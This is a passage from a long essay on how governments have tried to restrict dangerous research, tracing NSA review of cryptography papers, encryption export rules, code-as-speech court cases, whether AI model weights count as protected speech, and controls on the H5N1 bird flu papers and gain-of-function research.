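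Meanwhile the NSA had turned to patent secrecy orders. On 21 April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received one covering a device for protecting computer data. The order didn't explain the danger, and it required him to name everyone who had seen the work, though his department had been sending a technical report on it to anyone who asked. The government withdrew the order in June after newspapers covered the case. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error, since the material was already in print.

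Around the same time, Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones. Inman had approved this one personally because his staff disagreed about the risk and he thought it better to err on the side of security. The government lifted the order in October, and the inventors got a patent in 1980. Inman complained to the House Committee on Government Operations that the dispute had given the scrambler excellent publicity.

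### Voluntary review

Inman then sought a new law, and NSA lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years. Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer controls on trade and research, and the bill never became law. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He suggested that any restriction should cover only a small core of information, that the government should have to justify it before a judge, and that anyone who lost money should be compensated. These safeguards would have protected scientists better than the Atomic Energy Act does.

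The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. The House committee found that by mid-September 1980 nobody had given the group's public members the Justice Department's opinion, which would have shown them how weak the government's legal position was.

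The group proposed its voluntary scheme in 1981. The NSA would invite authors to send it their cryptography papers when they submitted them to a journal. It would return each paper promptly and explain, as far as secrecy allowed, any changes or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the advice. Davida cast the only dissenting vote, arguing that nobody could separate basic research from working systems in this field and that a voluntary scheme might become a compulsory one.

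By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, reaching an agreement with the authors in both cases. The reviews lasted about ten years, until encryption had too many uses for the scheme to keep working. The agency sometimes took the researchers' side. In 1987 it helped lift a secrecy order that the Army had requested on a patent application by Shamir and two colleagues. The application covered an early use of zero-knowledge proofs, the technique Google used in 2026 to withhold its quantum circuits.

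The scheme did not stop or even slow research, as Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, writes in *Lessons from Suppressing Research*. But its designers aimed only to catch the rare paper that would damage a system in use, and it may have caught two. No one can know what the NSA would have done if an author had refused, and an author with a really dangerous result might never have sent it in. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. None seems to have appeared in the 1980s, though the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026 might have qualified.

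Wallerstein doubted that the model would be easy to copy. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than a hundred papers a year. The reviewing agency also knew the subject at least as well as the researchers did.

The NSA also continued to seek control through research funding. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not pay for part of a project because the NSA wanted to fund that part. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency would classify the results. The NSF eventually paid, on condition that Adleman let it review anything potentially classifiable and that he wait up to 60 days before publishing. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a milder version. The Corson panel later proposed a similar 60-day wait for the few university projects it considered sensitive.

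### Encryption as a munition

The arms rules restricted products much more effectively than papers. A company that wanted to sell encryption abroad needed a State Department licence, and the NSA advised on the decision. At first the licensing requirement cost the country little. Exports of cryptographic devices came to $800,000 in fiscal 1978 and $1.8 million the next year, nearly all of it for scrambling speech.

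By the early 1990s ordinary software contained encryption. The US government readily approved exports with 40-bit keys, and some companies sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, but in 1995 a French student broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using idle time on other people's computers.

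Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free program called PGP that let anyone protect their email with strong encryption. In June 1991 he gave it to friends, one of whom helped put it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors in California began investigating in 1993 whether this counted as exporting a weapon without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone and declined to give a reason.

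The investigation probably frightened some programmers, but it did nothing to retrieve the program, which people abroad were already using and improving. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. The rules required a licence to export the program on a disk but not to export the book, which a reader could scan to recreate the program.

### Why the rules changed

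The Clinton administration first tried to allow strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for telephones and computers. Officials with legal authority could use a spare key to decrypt what it protected. Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, and few people bought the device.

In December 1996 the administration moved commercial encryption off the Munitions List (Bureau of Export Administration, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, 1996). Companies now dealt with the Commerce Department, but the move also brought new controls. Exporters could sell 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. Unlike most other software, encryption software remained subject to licensing even if it was already public. In 1998 EFF showed how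 weak the permitted standard was by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in under three days.

The main change came in January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers abroad, usually after a technical review. They could sell retail products to governments too. Sales to seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained banned. Programmers could post source code for anyone to use if they told the bureau where it was. Posting code online did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country, even though people there could download it. In 2002 the bureau's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), further relaxed the rules for strong mass-market products.

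Commerce was probably the strongest reason governments eased their controls. Online shops and banks needed encryption that worked across borders, and foreign companies could supply it if American ones could not. A study in March 1994 had already found encryption products in 33 countries. France, which had restricted encryption even at home, allowed the free use of keys of up to 128 bits in 1999. In its 2000 rule, Washington promised to keep American exporters from being disadvantaged if the EU let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. Later that year it removed the 30-day waiting period for sales to the EU and eight other countries.

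Sales are a weaker explanation for why the government freed source code that programmers gave away. The bureau said the change was partly a response to open-source development, in which programmers publish their code for others to use and improve. Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn and Peter Junger had sued over the encryption rules, and an appeals court had sided with Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the White House announced the new policy. Officials probably also wanted to avoid a worse defeat in court.

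The last reason was that strong encryption also protects the country that allows it. Wallerstein had warned in 1982 that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with data, and that too much secrecy about encryption could make this easier. By 1999, banks and businesses relied on the internet, which made this danger much more pressing.

### The rule for public source code

Section 742.15 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, still covers this subject. Its current posted version, last updated in February 2025, places publicly available encryption source code outside the EAR, so the code's author needs no licence and does not have to wait for a review. The code can qualify even if companies must pay royalties to sell products based on it.

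An author has to notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. The author emails the code's web address, or a copy of the code, to BIS and the government's encryption request coordinator. An author who sent the address has to send a new notice only if the code moves, while one who sent a copy must send another whenever the cryptographic functions change. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, a guide for open-source projects, explains that the email to the coordinator goes to the NSA.

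Until 2021 the notice requirement covered standard cryptography too. BIS's guidance page, *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR*, still implies that every author must send an email, but the regulation clearly exempts most of them. The requirement is much milder than a secrecy order, because the government learns where the code is but gets no chance to stop its release.

Encryption software whose code is unpublished is still controlled. The regulation requires a licence to export it anywhere except Canada, though most products qualify for an exception. The stated reason for the control is what the software can do, rather than any ideas it may convey. Published software can do the same things, so the distinction between public and private code is more a practical compromise than a consistent principle.

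### What the two sides lost and gained

Inman later said that the damage to American intelligence was smaller than he had feared, because foreigners adopted the new methods slowly. Bomgardner likewise concludes that the NSA continued to do its job successfully, often with academic help. Both accounts come from the agency's side, and outsiders cannot check them against secret records. But Hellman, once the agency's opponent, also said that people who try to use strong encryption often make mistakes that leave their messages easy to read. The export rules may also have slowed adoption, since they kept strong encryption out of many products for years. Nobody can say how much the agency would have lost without those rules. Some of the loss may have come later. In 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of about a billion users so that even the company could not read them.

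The gains are easier to see. Public-key methods protect online payments, software updates and ordinary web browsing. In the 1990s criminals copied the identities of mobile phones so that drug dealers could make anonymous calls, until cryptographic checks stopped this. Bellovin thinks the NSA "won by losing", because civilian encryption helped it protect the country. Inman came to a similar view after thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision again, he would want to know how quickly the academics could make their systems available.

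The export rules also left weak encryption in software. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s programmers included weak, export-grade methods so that American websites could communicate with browsers sold abroad. Companies no longer needed these methods after 2000, but many never removed them.

In March 2015 researchers at Inria, Microsoft and other institutions announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted a connection could ask the website for an export-grade RSA key, which many browsers accepted because of programming errors. Breaking one of these 512-bit keys took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's.

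Two months later another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie-Hellman method. After a week of preparation on one widely used number, the team could break individual connections in about a minute. In 2016 a third attack, DROWN, used old 40-bit encryption to read connections protected by modern full-strength keys. About a third of all secure web servers were vulnerable.

Nobody knows how often criminals or spies used these weaknesses before software companies fixed them. The companies share the blame because they kept obsolete code, and FREAK also depended on their mistakes. But without the export rules, they would have had little reason to write export-grade methods. The weaknesses also exposed people in the United States, who had always been allowed to use full-strength encryption.

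## Is a file that works like a machine protected as speech?

The export rules treated the printed PGP code more leniently than the same code on a disk, which a computer could use directly. People can study source code, design files for 3D printers and the weights of AI models, but machines can also use them. American judges have disagreed since the 1990s about how far the First Amendment's protection of speech covers such files.

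### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

A court first has to decide whether the First Amendment covers the file. If it doesn't, the government can restrict the file about as freely as it restricts power tools. If it does, the government can still restrict the file but has to justify doing so, and how strong the justification must be depends mostly on the government's aim.

When the government objects to what the speech communicates, courts apply strict scrutiny. The law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and governments usually lose. When the government has another aim and affects speech only incidentally, as when a city limits the volume of concerts, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The government then needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Governments often win these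 cases because they don't have to choose the least restrictive measure. A rule that requires permission before publishing may also be subject to the presumption against prior restraint.

### The encryption lawsuits

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn tested whether the State Department would treat a book and a disk differently. He asked whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier containing printed source code for several encryption methods. The department replied that it did not control the book's export. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article".

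Philip Karn sued after the State Department let him export the book *Applied Cryptography* without a license but required one for a disk containing source code printed in the book. He argued that there was no meaningful difference between the two. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Charles Richey, a federal judge in Washington, sided with the government. Richey assumed without deciding that the code was speech, and held that the export rule applied regardless of the code's content and passed intermediate scrutiny. He thought the dispute was a policy question for the president and Congress. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the administration had moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department.

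Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had more success at first. He sued in February 1995 over the licence he needed to publish an encryption program. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech, which no court had done before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She later struck down the State Department's licensing rules as a prior restraint, and then the Commerce Department's version.

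In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. It objected that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. The rules set no deadline or standards for a decision, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. The majority gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The dissenting judge saw encryption source code as a tool for building something, even if academics also used it to show one another what they had built.

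People still cite this opinion for the idea that code is speech, but it is not binding law. The government asked for a rehearing in June, as the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) announced. In September the judges voted to rehear the case, and the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein argued the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel held that he lacked standing to challenge them.

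The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, was a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. A court then considers what the code does when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would directly reduce it. The judges accepted that national security could justify a restriction, but could not tell from the evidence whether it did in this case. They sent the case back for the trial court to consider the relaxed rules.

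None of the three lawsuits therefore produced a lasting appeal ruling on whether the government could have kept its encryption controls.

### The program that unlocked DVDs

In 2001, a court went further in a case about copying films. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans the distribution of tools for getting around copy protection.

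In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, agreed that code can be speech. It reasoned that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that a recipe is speech even though it calls for an oven. But a cook has to read a recipe, understand it and decide to follow it, whereas someone can run a program with one click without understanding it. The court therefore treated DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, as a mixture of speech and function, and held that Congress was restricting only the function. It compared the program to a skeleton key that opens jail cells, since a ban on such keys would not become a ban on speech because some of them had a slogan on them.

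The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and the studios won. It held that preventing unauthorised access to films was a substantial interest, and that Corley had not suggested any way to share the information in DeCSS without also distributing the working program. The court also adopted the trial judge's view of causation. The law can normally wait until someone misuses information and then punish that person, but the judge thought it safe to assume that somebody would misuse DeCSS, and every recipient could pass on perfect copies.

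The comparison with a key works well for someone who wants to copy a film, but less well for a programmer who wants to learn. A slogan on a key has nothing to do with how the key works, but a programmer who wants to understand DeCSS has to study the instructions that do the decrypting. The judges recognised this problem and wrote that they had to accept either some loss of communication or some unlawful decryption, and that the choice belonged to Congress.

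### Printable guns

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, and his company Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable, single-shot plastic pistol. Visitors downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then wrote that posting the files might be an unlicensed export of weapons data, and told the company to remove them while officials decided. The company complied, but other websites already had copies. The department took about two years to rule on the files.

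Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in 2015. The next year a federal appeals court in New Orleans voted two to one not to let the company repost the files while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. It reasoned that wrongly keeping them offline would delay the company, but that nobody could undo a wrongful release. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article, although by 2016 the Liberator files had been circulating for three years. The dissenting judge complained that the majority had left a prior restraint in place without examining it.

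In June 2018 the Trump administration settled. It agreed to let the company publish the files, promised to change the rules, and paid nearly $40,000. Several states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the government from carrying out the agreement. In November 2019 the judge cancelled the government's permission to publish because officials had not properly explained their change of mind. His ruling rested on administrative law and did not decide whether the files were speech.

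### A file that stays controlled after publication

In January 2020 the administration announced that it was moving many ordinary firearms from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's. Under the usual Commerce exclusion for published information, this would have freed the gun files. The Commerce Department added an exception to prevent this. The EAR still apply to posted software or technology that meets these conditions:

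- It is for producing a controlled firearm, or its frame or receiver, the central part that holds the firing mechanism.
- It is in an electronic format such as G-code, a list of commands for a machine tool.
- It is ready to go into a printer or machine tool that will make the gun or the part.

Further lawsuits by the states delayed the move for gun files until 2021. The exception does not cover an essay about a gun, or drawings of it in a printed book. It also restricts exports rather than publication, so an American company can still supply files to Americans if it blocks access by foreigners. But a file that only Americans may download is not published in the ordinary sense, so in practice the exception limits open publication.

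The exception matters beyond guns because it breaks with the principle that publication ends export control. It also defines the controlled item by whether a machine can use it immediately, rather than by its subject. Officials could write a similar rule for model weights that are ready to load and run, without restricting papers about the model.

The rule on gun files is a rather weak legal precedent. It is a regulation, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether it is constitutional. The same regulations exempt public encryption source code, even though that code works as soon as someone compiles it, so the government has no consistent policy on working files. A language model also has far more uses than a gun file, including writing and research, and a ban on posting one would burden much more speech.

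### The 2026 ruling on functional code

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, which took its files offline and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. That November the state made it a crime to distribute files for printing guns to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company went back online in 2020, but it now screens visitors and turns away New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence and anyone abroad.

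On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, after years of argument over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. The three judges agreed with earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Under the ruling, whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose.

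The judges rejected the comparison with a musical score, because performing music is always expressive and running code often is not. They added that robbing a bank would teach bank robbery very well, yet nobody has a right to do it. The company also argued that its files were protected simply because they were information, but the judges thought code was closer to an aeronautical chart, which courts have treated as a technical product like a compass.

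The company's complaint listed many file formats but did not explain what each file contained or how people used it. In *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), the Second Amendment Foundation objects that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. That is partly true, but the trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add the missing facts, and they declined.

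Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) welcomes the decision as a victory for gun control, but its headline overstates the ruling, since the court did not decide whether gun design files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protection, if they can persuade judges that their code is expressive. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness, arguing that the ruling had split the appeals courts.

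### Are model weights speech?

The Third Circuit's approach makes it harder to argue that model weights are protected speech, because a file of weights is even harder to read than object code. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. Nobody can look at a few thousand weights and say what they mean, as a programmer can with a few lines of source code.

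Researchers do study model weights, using software to work out how a model represents ideas, and they need the actual numbers to check one another's findings. The Second Circuit also said that a work does not lose protection just because it is hard to read. But the court was discussing code that experienced programmers could read, and a file can be useful to scientists, as a soil sample is, without being a message from its author.

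A second argument for protection concerns the developer's choices. An article in Lawfare argues that there is a case for applying strict scrutiny to laws regulating language models because they are models of expression itself, though it acknowledges that the point is contestable. Developers choose the texts a model learns from and shape how it answers. Some also write documents setting out the values they want it to have. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees a First Amendment problem in regulating what those documents contain. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether this would still apply if a company let an AI model decide what to remove.

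The argument from choice seems strong for the documents and for a law about a model's political opinions. It is weaker for the weights as a whole, because training automatically sets nearly all of the numbers and no person chose any of them to express an idea.

Opponents of protection rely mainly on the argument that these files perform a function. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a ban on transmitting dangerous weights would target what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even for source code. The Second Circuit treated a program as functional even though someone has to start it, and the same reasoning could apply to weights, which need other software to run them.

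However, a language model's main function is to produce words, which makes it unlike DeCSS or a gun file. If the government fears that a model will break into computers by itself, the danger comes from what the machine does, and the comparison with a skeleton key is a good one. But if it fears that the model will give someone instructions for making a poison, that person still has to read, understand and act on them, just as with a printed recipe. A court might well conclude that the government is objecting to the content of the instructions, and apply strict scrutiny. The government could still win, since preventing mass poisoning is a compelling interest, but it would have to show that no milder restriction would work.

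The last argument is about the audience's rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it. People therefore have some right to receive speech, even from a foreign sender, and might claim a similar right to download a foreign model. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that a model's output is speech, and that the alternative is to let the government decide which answers the model may give.

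In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. That right helps a hosted model more directly than an open-weight one, because the user of a hosted model receives words. Someone who downloads weights receives a means of producing words, so they would also have to show that they can't readily get those words some other way.

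*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms and the outputs people use it to create, but not its weights. The conclusion about weights seems the best guess for a company that distributes them as a working product. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a scientist who posts weights so that others can examine them has a better claim to protection, even if the file is identical. But anyone can use a public file as a product, so a court that protected the scientist's posting would in effect let everyone have the model.

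### Licensing weights as if they were speech

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, also warned that the government may need to tailor its rules on open models to the First Amendment.

The Bernstein case suggests that a licensing law would need published criteria, a deadline for officials, and a way to challenge their decisions in court. In 1965 the Supreme Court set stricter conditions for film censorship. The censor had to act quickly, and to stop a film it had to go to court and prove its case. The judge then had to decide promptly. The Court has since been more lenient with permits that don't depend on content, such as those for events in public parks. A licence that depended only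 on a model's technical abilities might qualify for the more lenient treatment, but a government can't count on that while judges still disagree about how to treat code.

Vagle's advice is sensible. If Congress left out the safeguards, a court that later decided weights are speech could strike down the whole system, perhaps while officials were trying to stop a dangerous release. But the safeguards would require judges to assess secret evidence about a model's abilities within weeks, and if officials missed a deadline, the developer could publish something that nobody can take back.

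Even a well-designed licence would have to do some good to survive intermediate scrutiny. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a model is published, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A government would therefore have a better case for stopping the first release of an unusually dangerous model than for banning one that people have already copied. It would also struggle to justify a ban if a foreign developer had posted an equally capable model.

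## How do governments handle dangerous findings about pathogens?

The United States had a secret biological weapons programme, centred on Fort Detrick in Maryland, until President Nixon ended it in 1969. Most biologists were not involved in it. Health agencies, agricultural agencies and drug companies funded most American biology and rarely had a military reason to keep the results secret.

In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators, killing five people. Officials began to ask whether biologists were publishing too much. But no law made dangerous biological findings secret as soon as they were made, and no agency knew biology as well as the NSA knew cryptography. President Bush gave several civilian agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the power to classify information. That power was little help with findings that university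 teams had already made in open laboratories.

A National Academies committee, chaired by the MIT geneticist Gerald Fink, compared biology with nuclear physics and cryptography in 2004. The leading cryptography journal printed about 20 papers a year, while the American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals printed about 6,000, so reviewers would have far more to read in biology. Biology also has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium, since many laboratories could grow enough of a pathogen to cause illness and panic. That makes the knowledge more dangerous, but secrecy also does more harm, because vaccine research depends on the same basic science as weapons research.

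### The first disputed papers

In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control rodent fertility reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that could infect vaccinated mice. Critics worried that someone might try the same thing with a human virus, but the paper was already in print. In 2003 an American team repeated the experiment with federal money, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members of Congress complained about the synthetic poliovirus of 2002, again after publication.

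Journal editors then tried to set their own rules. Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research* that in February 2003 a group of 32 called on scientists and fellow editors to withhold data that could help someone make a biological weapon. The group also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to check them, which can conflict with withholding data.

Fink's committee preferred to have scientists review risky work before it began. It named seven kinds of experiment to be reviewed, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to spread. The university committees that already checked genetic engineering projects for safety would review these too. HHS followed part of this advice and created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. But Kraemer and Gostin complained in 2012 that the government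 had still not set up the university reviews.

In 2005 HHS asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a mathematical model of botulinum toxin contamination in the milk supply. The journal held the paper for about a month while it met officials, then published it. Later that year HHS asked the new board about a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. The board supported publication, and the authors added a passage on safety and the benefits to public health. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had objected, unless the government had classified the work.

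### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that it could, at least between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*.

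The government asked the board to review both papers that autumn. Its members unanimously advised the journals to publish the general result but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. They knew of no earlier recommendation like it in the life sciences. HHS agreed and passed the advice on, according to its statement of 20 December 2011, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

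The request was probably constitutional because it was not binding, but Kraemer and Gostin thought threatening to cut off the teams' grants could have violated the First Amendment. In 1991 a federal court had ruled for Stanford University against an NIH clause that required the university to seek approval before publishing early results on artificial hearts. But the two lawyers admitted that courts have been inconsistent about what conditions a government may attach to its money.

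On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu scientists announced that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed it. The pause lasted a year, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

### Why the restricted channel failed

The board's plan depended on getting the missing details to people who needed them, such as health officials watching for new strains. The government promised to build a secure way to do this but could not get one working in time. Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, later listed the practical problems at a meeting described in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Someone would have to hold the data, choose who could see them, and prevent leaks from every university and public health laboratory that received a copy. *Nature* decided in 2012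 on a general policy of not removing key findings or sending them only to selected readers.

American law made the plan even harder to carry out. If the government kept the details, someone might request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to many federal records. Kraemer and Gostin concluded that calling the details "sensitive" would not reliably prevent their release and that agencies would have to classify them. But officials can't easily send classified files to a flu laboratory in Indonesia or Egypt. Researchers who agreed to keep results from general circulation could also lose the exclusion from export controls for fundamental research.

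Withholding the results also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed on a framework for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. The two teams had received their samples through the WHO's network. If rich countries withheld the results, the countries that had supplied the virus might stop sending samples. The WHO warned that December that the research must not undermine the agreement.

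In February 2012 the WHO brought scientists and other flu experts together in Geneva. The participants favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. Fouchier told Scientific American that he was pleasantly surprised by how much they agreed on (*Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*).

### The reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. Its members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific changes.

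According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. They also thought knowing the mutations might help health officials spot dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. Fouchier had said in February that his virus was less deadly and spread less easily than the first press reports suggested, according to MDedge.

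The six dissenters read the same manuscript and thought Fouchier's virus looked as dangerous as the natural strain it came from. They doubted that surveillance was good enough to use the new information soon and feared that officials might watch for the laboratory's mutations and miss others that mattered more. Michael Osterholm, a board member, later complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

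The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the board was wrong the first time. The second time, it was judging different manuscripts with more information. By then it knew that no secure channel existed for sharing the details, so they had to be either published or withheld from nearly everyone. Both sides still wanted a controlled way to share such results, and even the majority advised leaving out any further information that would help someone make a virus both deadly and airborne.

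The health secretary accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody is known to have used either paper to do harm. Flu laboratories have since checked new strains for the mutations, although it is hard to show that this has prevented an outbreak.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science* in Washington. EU export rules covered technology related to dangerous pathogens, and Dutch officials decided that sending the paper would be an export. Fouchier objected that the work was basic research on its way to publication. He eventually applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it in late April 2012. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court, arguing that he had never needed one.

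In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It read the exemptions for basic research and public information narrowly, because the rules were meant to stop the spread of weapons. The court thought Fouchier's experiments had a practical aim and went beyond what was already public, even if he had used known techniques. European virologists protested that by this standard they might need licences for much of their ordinary work.

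An appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside in July 2015 but did not decide whether Fouchier had needed a licence. It held that Erasmus no longer had enough at stake to bring the case, since it had received the licence it asked for.

The licence caused little delay, but for a few weeks Dutch officials could have stopped a paper that American officials had already cleared. Kawaoka did not need a licence because American rules exempted manuscripts. The appeal ruling left unclear whether other European researchers need a licence to submit a similar paper. A scientist who wrongly assumes they don't need one could break the law, so it is safer to ask, which gives the government a chance to refuse.

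### From papers to experiments

Several members of the board thought the dispute had started too late. By the time an editor has a manuscript, the virus exists, several people know how to make it, and rumours may have spread. A government can avoid most of this by declining to fund the experiment, and it has much more freedom to refuse a grant than to stop a publication.

American policy has moved in that direction since 2012:

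| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on "dual use research of concern" | Made federal funders review seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins |
| September 2014 | Policy for institutions | Made universities carry out the first review |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped new money for making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals |
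| 2017 | Framework for potential pandemic pathogens | Replaced the pause with a review at HHS |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Covered more pathogens and experiments, from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended "dangerous gain-of-function" research and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy on high-risk life sciences research | Banned federal funding for such research |

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Much of it is harmless, but most of the debate over it is about work that makes a pathogen deadlier or easier to catch.

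Under the 2012 policy, a funder that found a risk could agree with the researchers on a plan to reduce it, including how and when to publish. The Federation of American Scientists noted that if nothing milder would work, the funder could classify the research or stop funding it. The policy covered only 15 listed agents, which made it easy to apply, but it caught some harmless studies and missed risky work on other agents.

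Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 strengthened the case for pausing some pathogen research. The pause that followed stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let 10 of them continue. The 2017 framework that replaced it was much less restrictive in practice, and HHS had reviewed only three projects under it by 2022.

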